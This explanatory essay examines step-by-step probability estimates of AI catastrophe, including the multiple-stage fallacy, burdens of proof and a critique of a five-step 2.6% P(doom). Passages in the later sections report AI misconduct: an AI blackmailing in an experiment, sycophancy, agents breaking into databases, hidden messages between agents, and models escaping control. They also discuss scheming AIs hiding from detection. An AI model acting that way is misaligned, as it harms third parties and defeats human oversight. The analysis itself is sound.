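# Can Multiplying the Steps Show That AI Risk Is Low? The Dispute over Chained Probabilities and the Burden of Proof

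## What is a "multiply the steps" argument, and what is in dispute?

A "multiply the steps" argument estimates how likely a complicated outcome is by listing the things that must all happen for it to occur, giving each a probability, and multiplying. In debates about artificial intelligence, people mostly use it to argue that catastrophe is unlikely. In a simple version, four things must happen for AI to destroy humanity: companies build machines far more capable than people, the machines end up with goals that conflict with human ones, nobody catches the problem in time, and the machines succeed in overpowering everyone. None of these is certain, so proponents conclude that the chance of all four happening is small. If each step has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the product is about 6%.

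In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, the commentator Richard Hanania argues that people who expect AI to kill everyone must be right at every point, while a sceptic needs to be right only once. Suppose there are ten objections to the doom story and each has only a 20% chance of being true. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, which leaves an 89% chance that the story is wrong somewhere. Hanania then lists eight objections of his own, with probabilities that he says he made up. They range from 10% (AI will simply be benevolent) to 35% (AI research will stagnate indefinitely), and together they give a 12% chance that all eight fail. He then multiplies by 0.6 twice, for the chance that anyone could do anything about the danger and the chance that politics would let them, and gets a 4% chance of a threat that people could avert. He thinks 4% is enough to justify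 some people working on the problem, but not to justify saying that disaster is more likely than not.

Critics of such estimates mostly dispute the list of steps, the probabilities assigned to them, or the assumption that everything off the list is safe. They rarely object to the multiplication itself. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gave a name to the practice of making an outcome look improbable by listing many stages and giving each a middling probability. The two sides also disagree about which of them has the burden of proof.

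### Terms used in the debate

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend or value, and misalignment is the failure to do so. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building one would end life on Earth. The Argument's review of the book, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, defines superintelligence as AI "smarter than humans at everything".

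As a working definition, an existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys several competing definitions in *Concepts of Existential Catastrophe* and warns that the notion is less clear than its popularity suggests. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) counts extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of human autonomy. It does not count a world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people considerable freedom in their own lives. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, would add a world where people survive with lives so poor that the result is as bad as extinction.

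P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Definitions vary, so two people can report different figures while agreeing about what will happen. They may also have different periods in mind. Cappelen and his co-authors consider the next few thousand years, while many people who quote a P(doom) are thinking of the next few decades.

Nobody can get a P(doom) by counting past cases, because there are none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three broad concepts of probability: the strength of the evidence for a claim, a person's degree of confidence, and a physical feature of things like radium atoms. A P(doom) is a degree of confidence, though people who argue over one usually think evidence should constrain it.

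### The product rule

The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the probability of B on the assumption that A has happened. A fair die has a 1/6 chance of landing on 1. Given that it lands on an odd number, the chance is 1/3. The usual definition is a ratio:

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) is above zero.

For the die, that is 1/6 divided by 1/2. Multiply both sides of the definition by P(A) and the result is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). Now treat "A and B" as a single event and do the same thing again with C:

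P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

This is the product rule, and it extends to any number of steps. A step-by-step estimate is a probability calculated this way.

Everyone accepts the rule because it is the definition of conditional probability, rearranged. The steps need not be independent, and the rule applies to degrees of confidence as well as to dice rolls. Some theorists treat conditional probability as basic and write axioms for it directly, but they keep the multiplication. Even hostile critics of particular estimates accept the method. Harms attacks one blogger's staged calculation in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* but agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes good.

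As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the mathematics of probability lets people compute new probabilities from ones they already have, but it gives them no starting values except in the trivial cases of certainty and impossibility. A person who puts 50% on "the machines end up with goals that conflict with human ones" therefore has to defend that number with something other than the multiplication rule.

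The conditions in the formula are easy to drop by accident, and dropping them can change the answer greatly. For example, suppose a jar of jelly beans is equally likely to be all red, all green or all blue. What is the chance that the first three beans out of the jar are all blue?

The chance that all three beans are blue is 1/3. The first bean has a 1/3 chance of being blue, and if it is, the jar is a blue jar and the other two beans are certain to be blue as well, which gives 1/3 × 1 × 1 = 1/3. Each draw, considered alone, also has a 1/3 chance of being blue, but multiplying those chances gives 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27, or just under 4%, which is too low. For a hundred draws the right answer is still 1/3, while the same mistaken method gives around 2 in 10^48. The probability for each separate draw is correct, but the mistake is to multiply these unconditional probabilities where the rule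 calls for conditional ones.

A less tidy example shows how the later probabilities should change. Suppose a jar is equally likely to hold 90% blue beans or 10% blue beans, and someone draws three times, putting the bean back each time. The first bean has a 50% chance of being blue. If it is blue, the jar is more likely to be the mostly blue one, so the chance of a second blue bean rises to 82%. After two blue beans, the chance of a third is 89%. The chance of drawing three blue beans is therefore 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36.5%. That is nearly three times the 12.5% you would get by using 50% for every draw, which is the chance of blue on each draw considered alone.

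Multiplying can also give an answer that is too high. If someone draws two beans from a jar of one blue and two red, without putting the first back, each bean has a 1/3 chance of being blue. Multiplying gives a 1/9 chance that both are blue, but the true chance is zero because the jar holds only one blue bean. Multiplying the steps' separate probabilities therefore gives too low an answer when success at one step makes the next more likely, and too high an answer when it makes the next less likely. Which case applies to AI risk depends on facts about AI.

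Hanania's list has a version of this problem, which he partly concedes. He gives a 30% chance to the objection that alignment will turn out to be fairly trivial, and 25% to the objection that AI systems will not seek power unless somebody programs them to. He wonders whether the second objection is just a part of the first. If it is, the power objection fails whenever alignment is not trivial, so its factor in the product should be 1, not 0.75. This change raises the chance that all eight objections fail from 12% to 16%. He also says that two of his objections about the nature of intelligence are "conceptually pretty close". Folding the less likely one into the other raises the figure further, to 22%, nearly double the original estimate, even though the probability he gives each objection has not changed.

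His answer is that there are more ways to divide the objections than to combine them, so a longer list would make the doom story look less plausible. This does not work as it stands, because splitting "alignment is trivial" into three ways it might be trivial leaves the total at 30% if the three cover the same possibilities as before. Only a new objection can lower the total, and only to the extent that it might be true when all the others are false.

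### Conjunctive and disjunctive outcomes

An outcome is conjunctive if several things must all happen for it to occur, and disjunctive if any one of several things is enough. A car starting is conjunctive because it needs fuel, a charged battery and a working starter motor. A car failing to start is disjunctive because either an empty tank or a flat battery can cause it.

If each of the three parts has a 90% chance of being in order, given that the ones before it are, the car has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, chance of starting. It has a 27% chance of failing to start, even though each part has only a 10% chance of being faulty when the ones before it are in order. A conjunctive outcome is at most as likely as its least likely condition. The chance of a disjunctive outcome is 1 minus the chance that every route fails, again calculated with conditional probabilities, and it is at least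 as high as the chance of the most likely route.

Real outcomes usually depend on a mix of conjunctive and disjunctive conditions. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the example of a disaster that happens if two conditions both hold or if a third holds alone, and treats purely conjunctive and purely disjunctive models as simplifications. It classifies the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's six-condition model of AI risk as conjunctive and an essay by Soares as disjunctive.

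The car example also shows the limits of calling an event conjunctive or disjunctive. Starting and failing to start are opposites, so if one is conjunctive, the other is disjunctive. The same is true of catastrophe and survival. The LessWrong post *ai doom is not only disjunctive* goes further, arguing that any event can be written as a string of "ands" or a string of "ors", and that ten conditions at 99% each do not make an outcome unlikely. Multiplied together, they make it about 90% likely. A commenter on Hanania's essay objected that AI could kill everyone in many ways and one is enough, so the same style of reasoning could prove that humanity is doomed. Using Hanania's own illustrative numbers, ten independent routes at 20% each would give an 89% chance of disaster.

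### Two burdens of proof

People in this debate often say that "the burden of proof" lies with the other side, but they use the phrase in two different senses. The argumentative burden of proof is the duty to give reasons for a claim before others have to accept it. The practical burden of proof is a rule about who must produce evidence before an activity may go ahead or be stopped.

In *On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations*, the philosopher Petar Bodlović (2020) draws a closely related distinction between cognitive and practical presumptions. A presumption is a claim that stands until someone gives good reason against it. Bodlović's example of a cognitive presumption is that the Earth is a globe. The evidence for this is so strong and familiar that anyone who denies it has to give reasons. The innocence of an accused person is a practical presumption. Courts adopt it because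 convicting an innocent person is a worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one, not because most defendants are innocent.

A person's estimate of the risk need not determine their view of who bears the burden of proof. A juror may think the accused is probably guilty, say at 70%, and still vote to acquit because the prosecution has not met the court's standard of proof. Similarly, someone could put P(doom) at 2% and still want developers to produce evidence of safety before they build a more powerful system. Someone else could put it at 20% and oppose any such rule, perhaps because they expect less careful developers elsewhere to continue anyway.

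They are not wholly separate, though. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, distinguish having enough evidence for a view from having to present it to others. A person who remarks that dinosaurs are extinct should have grounds for thinking so, but normally need not recite them. How much evidence is enough depends partly on what the person means to do. They argue that if an action would be extremely risky were some claim false, anyone relying on the claim should usually meet a higher standard than someone gathering evidence against it. Someone about to take visitors onto a building site needs better support for the claim that it is safe than someone idly wondering about it. Some people want to make this sort of demand into policy. The 1998 *Wingspread Statement*, which concerns threats to health and the environment, called for the burden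 to fall on whoever proposes an activity and not on the public.

The dispute over multiplication is tied to the dispute over the burden of proof because every list leaves something out. Someone who lists what disaster requires treats safety as the default, so doubt about any item counts towards safety, and so does any route to disaster missing from the list. Hanania does this openly. He places the burden of proof on "the side that has an elaborate story to tell", and he expects objections he has not yet thought of to push his 12% lower. Vredenburgh observes that debates about AI and existential risk usually begin this way, with humanity's survival as the background assumption. Cappelen and colleagues instead list survival stories, meaning ways in which humanity avoids catastrophe, and treat destruction as what happens if all of them fail, which they say puts the burden on the sceptics. Both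 they and Hanania multiply together the chances that the various escapes fail, eight in his case and four in theirs, but they treat unlisted escapes differently. Hanania assumes there are many and lowers his risk estimate, while the four-story model assumes that disaster follows if none of the four stories comes true. Neither starting point follows from the product rule, so each needs its own argument.

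## Why do critics call multiplying many steps a fallacy?

The name "multiple-stage fallacy" comes from an argument about Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination. In August 2015 Nate Silver, a statistician famous for his election forecasts, wrote in "Trump's Six Stages of Doom" that Trump would have to get through six stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on an explanatory website, lists them as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chance of the nomination at 2%.

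By the middle of March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's estimates for the remaining two gave him a 25% chance, but Yudkowsky pointed out that prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen, gave him 74%. That figure requires roughly a 90% chance that Trump collects the remaining delegates and an 80% chance that he then wins the convention. Yudkowsky allowed that a low estimate might have been reasonable the previous August, but he objected to the idea that Trump, after passing four stages, would still have only a 50% chance at each of the last two.

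Silver's reasons for doubting Trump suggest why the stages were linked. Darrow (2016), in *Donald Trump's Success Stumps Analytics Whiz Nate Silver*, reported that Silver's team had started from three ideas: heavy television coverage was inflating Trump's support, he was a factional candidate of the kind who stalls at 20% or 30%, and the Republican establishment would stop him. Silver said in March 2016 that the third had turned out "mostly wrong", because the party was too disorganised to do much early on. But a party too disorganised to stop a candidate in Iowa would probably have the same trouble at the convention.

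The gap between 25% and 74% does not quite prove that Silver made a mistake. His 25% had to average over all the ways Trump might pass four stages, from scraping through to winning easily, and by March traders in the markets knew which had happened. But if 25% was the right average, Trump's chances could have been as high as 74% in at most about a third of those cases, and in that many only if he had no chance in the others. It is more likely that Silver's 50% figures were too low.

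Silver later admitted to getting the race wrong. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he was still putting Trump's chances considerably below 20% in late 2015. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016), the poll analyst Sam Wang agreed with Silver that he had never built a real statistical model. Wang was less impressed by Silver's suggestion that the starting figure should have been 10% to 12%, a range Wang thought would reduce the embarrassment while staying credible. Six stages with a 69% chance each multiply to 11%. Choosing 50% over 69% for each stage would be hard to justify from general knowledge of politics, yet it changes the answer by a factor of seven.

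### Yudkowsky's three faults

Yudkowsky attributes results like this to three mistakes: people don't update enough on the earlier stages having happened, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they give every stage a middling probability.

People who multiply the steps' separate probabilities update too little in the crudest way, because they don't update at all on the earlier steps having happened. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know they should update do so too little, because imagining that Trump has won four stages changes their beliefs less than watching him win them would.

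The error grows quickly with the number of steps. Suppose five steps work like draws from the earlier jar, so that we are equally likely to be in a good world, where each step has a 90% chance of succeeding, or a bad one, where each has a 10% chance. Multiplying 50% five times gives 3%, but the true chance that all five succeed is about 30%, the average of 59% in the good world and almost nothing in the bad one. The correct probability for each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded, rises from 50% for the first to about 90% for the fifth. After four successes the odds in favour of the good world are more than 6,000 to 1, so a forecaster who still gives the fifth step a 50% chance has ignored nearly all the evidence those successes would provide.

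Someone who understands all this might still move only halfway from 50% to the correct number each time. They would say 50%, 66%, 70%, 70% and 70%, which multiply to 11%. Each adjustment is in the right direction, but the result is still too low by a factor of more than two and a half.

Even when the steps are independent, hedging each estimate toward the middle can make the product far too low. If six steps each have a 95% chance, the product is 74%. A cautious forecaster who has read that people tend to be overconfident might lower each estimate to 80%, and the product falls to 26%. Being underconfident about every step thus makes the forecaster overconfident that the outcome won't happen. The problem gets worse with more steps. For 24 equal steps to multiply to 90%, each has to be 99.6%, and few people are comfortable giving that number for anything uncertain. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated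 sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

But hedging toward middling numbers makes the product too low only when the true probabilities are higher than the hedged ones. If two steps each have a 5% chance, their product is 0.25%. Someone who raises both to 20% gets 4%, which is sixteen times too high. A later section covers experiments on how people judge chains of events.

Yudkowsky did not think that overlooked routes mattered much in Silver's case, though Arbital notes that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that was supposed to be the sixth. A more general form of the complaint is that people try again when something goes wrong. In Yudkowsky's (2017) fictional dialogue *Hero Licensing*, a critic named Pat Modesto assesses his plan to write an exceptionally popular Harry Potter fan novel. Pat gives him an 80% chance of staying enthusiastic,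 50% of writing fast enough, 25% of producing the story he has in mind and 50% of learning quickly enough, which multiply to 5%. Yudkowsky's character replies that he could win an audience, lose his writing speed and still succeed, and that in Pat's universe "nobody ever tries harder or repairs something after it goes wrong". For example, four steps at 50% multiply to 6%, but if every failed step allows a second attempt with the same chance, each step rises to 75% and the product to 32%.

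Pat then offers to ask for the probability of each step given the earlier ones. Yudkowsky's character doubts that the numbers would change, because he thinks Pat was picking low numbers that sounded reasonable and would do so again. He thinks the whole method isn't worth repairing. He puts his own chance of success at 10%. To get that figure, he finds the odds at which he would feel nervous betting on either side and chooses a number in between. He trusts this approach because he has practised it on questions whose answers he could soon check.

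That is a respectable way to forecast, but nobody else can inspect the result, whereas anyone can dispute Pat's numbers line by line. Yudkowsky also chose examples that he knew had succeeded. He wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, when the novel was already a hit, and he chose Trump's campaign after it had beaten the forecast. A fair test of the method would also count the long chains that assigned low probabilities to events that did not happen.

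### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky's post also criticized Jeff Kaufman's *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman's blog post was about cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. He had heard guesses about the chance of success ranging from 1 in 2 to less than one in a million. He decided that he would pay the roughly $300 a year if the odds were at least 1 in 33, then listed about thirty things that could go wrong and gave each a probability.

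Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answered each charge. A footnote in his original post on cryonics had said that each probability assumed the earlier steps had succeeded. For example, he had given a low probability to the worry that running him as a computer simulation would be too expensive, because a world that had reached that step would probably have cheap, powerful computers. He had left out other routes to revival because he saw only one that mattered, and he put the chance of reviving the frozen body itself below 0.1%. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, since he had wanted cryonics to work and had set his threshold before doing the calculation.

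Kaufman also accepted some of the criticism. His first version had so many "other" categories that they alone came to a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected. He agreed that it is very hard to think as if the earlier steps had already happened, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post illustrated the difficulty with Kaufman's own numbers, which implied a chance of about 3% that the freezing and storage would both go well. If they did, it would probably be for some reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, that also made somebody much more likely to develop the technology for revival. Most of the later probabilities of failure should then come down, and it is doubtful that anyone can make all those adjustments in their head.

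A long list of steps does not have to give a tiny probability. For *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012), Kaufman and five other people went through the same 24 conditional questions, each deciding on an answer before hearing the others. Their estimates of the chance of success ranged from 65% down to Kaufman's 1 in 1,500. The most optimistic person must have averaged about 98% per step, so at least one of the six was willing to give extreme numbers. Kaufman disagreed most with the others over whether current freezing methods preserve enough of the brain. After reading comments by a neuroscientist, he gave a 95% chance that they do not, while the most optimistic person gave 0%. That answer alone makes his total twenty times lower, and it concerns a biological question that people can investigate. His other 23 answers still multiply to about 1 in 75. Six people on a bus home from a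 meetup are a small sample, but their answers are enough to refute the claim that the number of steps settles the result.

Kaufman also defends the method in general. He thinks it makes people work through what has to happen and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to be too optimistic about one's own plans. His best example of success is from business, where people estimate what share of potential customers will complete a purchase by multiplying the shares who get through each stage. He says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. Businesses can measure these conditional probabilities by counting how many of the people who reached one stage went on to the next, which AI forecasters cannot do. Another commenter recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a large forecasting study, used the method all the time. Two examples, one of them still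 unresolved, are too few to show whether the method helps or hurts, and Kaufman asked for more examples of both success and failure.

### Which fault matters most

In *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, the author is 75% confident that multiplying stages gives answers that are systematically too low. But the author thinks that when explaining why, people put too much weight on overlooked routes to the outcome and too little on errors in the conditional probabilities. The essay's main example is Carlsmith's model of AI takeover. The author says other routes to catastrophe exist in theory, but most of the probability of catastrophe probably does come from routes that meet Carlsmith's conditions.

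One general belief can affect many steps at once. Someone who thinks that incentives easily overpower caution will expect companies both to build dangerous AI systems and to deploy them. Someone who doubts this will give both steps low probabilities. When the doubter supposes, for the sake of the calculation, that companies have built the systems, they should become less doubtful and raise their probability for deployment. In practice, people suppose that the earlier step has happened without revising the general belief.

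The essay gives a second explanation, which applies even to people who have no such shared belief. Suppose a trader loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, on Walmart on Tuesday and on Pfizer on Wednesday. On Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against it on Boeing, despite having learned nothing about Boeing. People usually multiply the steps of a doom story because somebody else believes it. By the fourth step, they should be imagining a world in which that person has been right three times in a row, which is a reason to give more weight to that person's view of the fourth. This is a good point, but it holds only if the earlier steps were in dispute. If both sides expected the first three things to happen, seeing them happen gives no reason to trust one side over the other.

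The essay's author admits that the evidence for its general claim is thin. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report who gave a high probability to one stage tended to give high probabilities to others, but the author tells readers to put almost no trust in this comparison. It also shows only that the reviewers had different outlooks, and a reviewer with a consistent outlook can still multiply correctly. The author had often seen people say that the method gives low answers in practice, but had not seen good evidence that it does.

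### What the accusation can prove

A LessWrong commenter joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the product rule is false. The commenter agreed that people often treat optional stages as required, or fail to condition on earlier ones, but thought too many readers had remembered the fallacy's name and forgotten the explanation.

Multiplying many steps to get a tiny probability is sometimes sound. To win a lottery that draws six numbers from 49, a ticket must match all six. The chance that the first number drawn is on the ticket is 6/49. If it is, the chance that the second is too is 5/48, and so on down to 1/44 for the sixth. The product is about 1 in 14 million. This calculation is sound because every match is necessary and the probabilities come from counting.

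Calling an estimate a multiple-stage fallacy therefore gives people a reason to check it but doesn't refute it. To do that, a critic has to say which number is too low and why, or which route to the event the list of steps leaves out and how likely that route is. The event happening doesn't refute the estimate either, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty.

The label came up again when Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They multiplied conditional steps ranging from 16% to 95% and got 0.4%. Critics objected that the steps were correlated. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had allowed for this, because their 46% for a large enough expansion of chip production assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded and would otherwise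 have been much lower. Calling their method a fallacy doesn't settle whether they conditioned enough, which depends on facts about chip production.

One critic of their paper argued that a forecaster has perhaps a 90% chance of not underestimating the first step, 80% for the second, then 70%, 60%, 55% and 50%, which leaves an 8% chance of not underestimating any of the six. This objection also multiplies six made-up probabilities. And it assumes that a single underestimate ruins the whole calculation, although an overestimate at another step could cancel it out.

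People who expect disaster can make the same mistake. Harms gives a deliberately bad argument in which humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. Even with a 99% chance of survival each year, the chance of catastrophe over the century comes to 63%. Harms also warns that calling probabilities conditional does not make them so. He makes this criticism of the blogger Bentham's Bulldog's five-step estimate of 2.6%, which the next section examines.

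### Telling a sound chain from a bad one

The faults suggest some checks that a reader can run on any step-by-step estimate, whichever side produced it.

- Before choosing a number for a step, describe the world in which all the earlier steps have succeeded, including the most likely reason they did. If the number is the same as it would be for the step alone, either the steps really are independent or the forecaster has not updated.
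- Suppose that one step fails and ask whether the outcome could still happen, through a second attempt or by another route. If it could, the step is not strictly necessary and the product leaves something out.
- Merge some steps or split others. The total should stay the same. Kaufman's example is a person who gives 50% to a war, and also 50% each to a war with Russia and a war with China. Those numbers are consistent only if the person thinks that any war would be against both.
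- Estimate the opposite outcome with a separate chain. Someone who gets 5% for catastrophe and 10% for survival has made a mistake somewhere, because the two should add up to 100%.
- Work out how high the steps would have to be for the outcome to be likely. Six steps need to average 89% just to reach even odds. A forecaster who would never go above 80% on questions of this kind has ruled out a high answer before looking at any evidence.
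- Find out where each number comes from. A count of past cases deserves more trust than a guess, and if one guess accounts for most of the result, that is the one to argue about.
- If some of the steps have already happened, compare what the chain implies for the rest with the best current estimate. For Silver's forecast this was possible in March 2016, with two stages still to go.

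## Does the five-step estimate of 2.6% hold up?

Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, made this estimate in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence could kill everyone, but he thinks their near-certainty is unjustified because five things might prevent it. He gives each a chance of working if the ones above it have failed:

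- People never build superintelligent agents, meaning systems that make and carry out plans: 10%.
- Roughly today's training methods are enough to avoid catastrophic misalignment, which he calls alignment by default: 70%.
- Researchers find better alignment methods in time: 70%.
- A misaligned AI does something alarming before it is strong enough to win, and people shut it down: 60%.
- The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone: 20%.

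Disaster requires all five to fail, so he multiplies the chances of failure:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026, or 2.6%.

He originally gave the last item 30%, which made the total 2.3%. He lowered the 30% after learning that a personal computer could probably run an advanced model, which would make a rogue AI harder to contain.

Most of the 97.4% chance of avoiding disaster comes from alignment, with 63 percentage points from alignment by default and another 19 from further alignment work. Of the rest, 10 points come from never building superintelligence, about 5 from a shutdown, and less than 1 from the AI being unable to win.

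Adelstein knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, because each of his numbers assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. His 80% chance that AI could kill everyone, for example, applies to a world where superintelligence exists and nobody has aligned it or shut it down. He contrasted this with Silver's forecast, arguing that Trump would very likely get through the remaining stages if he got through three, but a misaligned AI that nobody has stopped might still be unable to kill everyone.

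Harms is an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation behind the book. He accepts that Adelstein avoids the most obvious mistakes but thinks Adelstein still commits all three faults that Yudkowsky described.

The contrast with Silver is weaker than Adelstein suggests, because Adelstein's five steps cover only three questions. Two steps concern whether people can align superintelligence, two whether they will refrain from building it or shut it down, and one whether it could win. A failed first attempt at alignment would be evidence about the second, just as Trump's win in New Hampshire was evidence about the convention.

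### Two chances to align it

Harms asks why alignment by default and alignment by further work are separate items. Merging them gives a 91% chance that one or the other succeeds, since 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. The total is still 2.6% (0.9 × 0.09 × 0.4 × 0.8), but people can judge the 91% figure directly.

The 91% is the chance that, if people build superintelligence, somebody finds a way to align it quickly enough and every developer that matters uses that method. Harms points out that safety measures may take money or time, and that companies racing each other may skip them. Adelstein himself describes alignment as "plausibly difficult". I doubt many people who think that would answer 91% if someone asked them for this chance as a single question. An answer of 80% would raise the total to 5.8%, and 75% would raise it to 7.2%.

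That mismatch doesn't prove that 91% is wrong. If someone gives two different answers to the same question depending on how it is divided, at least one has to change, but they can't work out which from the arithmetic alone.

A simple model shows what Adelstein has to believe to keep both his 70% figures. Suppose alignment is either easy, so that an attempt has a 90% chance of working, or hard, so that it has a 10% chance. For alignment by default to have a 70% chance, the chance that alignment is easy must be 75%. If alignment by default then fails, the chance that alignment is easy drops to 25%, because failure is much more likely if alignment is hard. The chance that further work succeeds is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 30%, compared with Adelstein's 70%.

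The model is pessimistic in giving years of determined research no better odds than ordinary training. If research would work half the time even when alignment is hard, the chance of success after the first failure rises to 60%. Getting back to 70% would require research to work about 63% of the time in the hard case. Adelstein may believe that, but then he needs reasons for optimism that still apply when ordinary training has failed.

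Harms argues that most of Adelstein's reasons don't hold up. Adelstein says that developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviour and punishes other behaviour, and can train it in many different environments. But he had already used these methods to support alignment by default. Further work matters only if these methods have failed, so he can't count them again.

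Adelstein also suggests ways to detect misalignment. Researchers could read an AI's written reasoning, put it in fake situations where it thinks it could do real harm, study its internal workings, or build a lie detector for it. Harms replies that catching an AI scheming doesn't fix the AI, and that more training might only teach it to look better behaved. The discovery might also frighten people into stopping AI development, but Adelstein already counts that possibility in his shutdown step.

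This criticism is strong for the training methods but weaker for detection, because a developer who can see a flaw can try several fixes and check which of them removes it. How much this helps depends on how well detection works against an AI that is trying to hide something.

One of Adelstein's reasons, mostly new at this point in the chain, is that AI systems could do much of the alignment research. He thinks people could check the results even if they didn't trust the AI that produced them. Harms answers that a plan has to hold up in every part, so verifying 90% of it is no more reassuring than verifying 90% of a bank's software when you don't trust the programmer. He also cites Yudkowsky's observation that people have argued for ten years about whether Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, is right. If people can't settle a dispute between two honest humans, they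 may do no better with an AI that could be lying. The difficulty of checking is a serious problem for any plan that people can test only by building superintelligence. It matters less for methods they can try on weaker systems first, though those methods would have to keep working on stronger ones.

### Is alignment by default likely?

The 70% for alignment by default matters more than any other number in the list because it accounts for nearly two thirds of the futures Adelstein considers. His main evidence is that existing AI models are friendly and that their written reasoning shows no serious plans to take over the world. He expects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to keep working as models improve. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second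 scores highly.

Harms objects that RLHF rewards a model for saying what people like to hear, so slaveholders who used it would get an AI that defended slavery. His real example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became excessively flattering because it was trained on human approval. He also says that current models don't think about taking over because such thoughts would not have been rewarded in training, and because the models have had little awareness of the opportunity. If he is right, we can infer little from the absence of such thoughts about what a more capable model would do.

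Part of this criticism is misdirected. In the comments on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reader named 1a3orn pointed out that Adelstein probably meant "RLHF" as shorthand for current alignment methods in general, and that no leading developer still relied on the simple version. Harms agreed that he should have considered this and added a note to his post saying that much of the section might fail. He also accepted that confusion could easily explain Claude's attempt at blackmail in an experiment by its developer, Anthropic, which is close to what Adelstein had argued about such experiments.

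Adelstein also made a concession. When Harms challenged the claim that existing models are nice, he replied that it was "not really that they were nice so much as that they weren't agentic". If models behaved well because they rarely acted on their own, their good behaviour is weak evidence about systems that act on their own.

There is now more evidence about systems that do. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, reports that AI agents have improved enormously since the middle of 2025, and that some AI systems, while admitting that it was wrong, have broken into other organisations' databases or sent each other messages hidden from human overseers. These systems had roughly the sort of training Adelstein relies on. None of them was trying to take over the world, and Adelstein's 70% is only a chance of avoiding *catastrophic* misalignment. Still, anyone who held that figure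 because models had been consistently friendly should now lower it.

### Two chances to stop it

Adelstein's case for a shutdown begins with the plausible claim that before any AI can take over the world, there will probably be weaker ones with similar aims, and some of them will try something and fail. One might make a bid for power or carry out a scheme that kills many people. People in the debate call such an event a warning shot. Adelstein expects a dramatic one to lead to a ban, and he compares it to the Chernobyl disaster, which turned countries against nuclear power.

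Harms doesn't dispute that there will be a period when AI is frightening but not yet unstoppable, but he asks whether enough people will be frightened enough to act in time. He counts five conditions within the 60% estimate for a shutdown: the AI has to be scary, and people have to notice, band together against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. Adelstein wrote in his review that five steps at 80% each multiply to about one in three. Harms quotes this back at him and concludes that 60% is far too high.

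So Harms also multiplies steps, but to argue that survival is unlikely, and the checks that apply to Adelstein apply to him. His five conditions are linked. Governments that had cooperated well enough to defeat a rogue AI could probably also agree on a ban. The ban might not need to be permanent, since a long delay could give researchers time to solve alignment. 80% is also no better supported than any other round number. At 90% each, the same five conditions multiply to 59%, almost exactly Adelstein's figure. Giving 95% to the first two and 80% to the other three produces 46%.

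His list is still useful because it shows where the difficulty lies. Chernobyl is a poor guide to whether countries would band together. Harms notes that countries did not close all their nuclear plants after the accident, and that some are building new ones today. Giving up nuclear power also removes the risk of an accident at a country's own plants, whatever its neighbours do, while giving up superintelligence protects a country much less if another one builds it. Harms thinks that after a disaster such as an AI-designed bioweapon, governments would more likely close civilian projects and race each other with their own.

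Events in 2026 partly support both sides. Robins says there have been several warning shots, including a widely reported incident in which OpenAI lost control of models that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Companies and officials responded by proposing changes to how developers work. Robins therefore raised his estimate of the chance that people would catch and stop a misaligned AI from 20% to 30%. Adelstein was right that trouble would come gradually enough for people to notice. But nobody has yet imposed a worldwide ban, and even after the increase, Robins's estimate is only half of Adelstein's.

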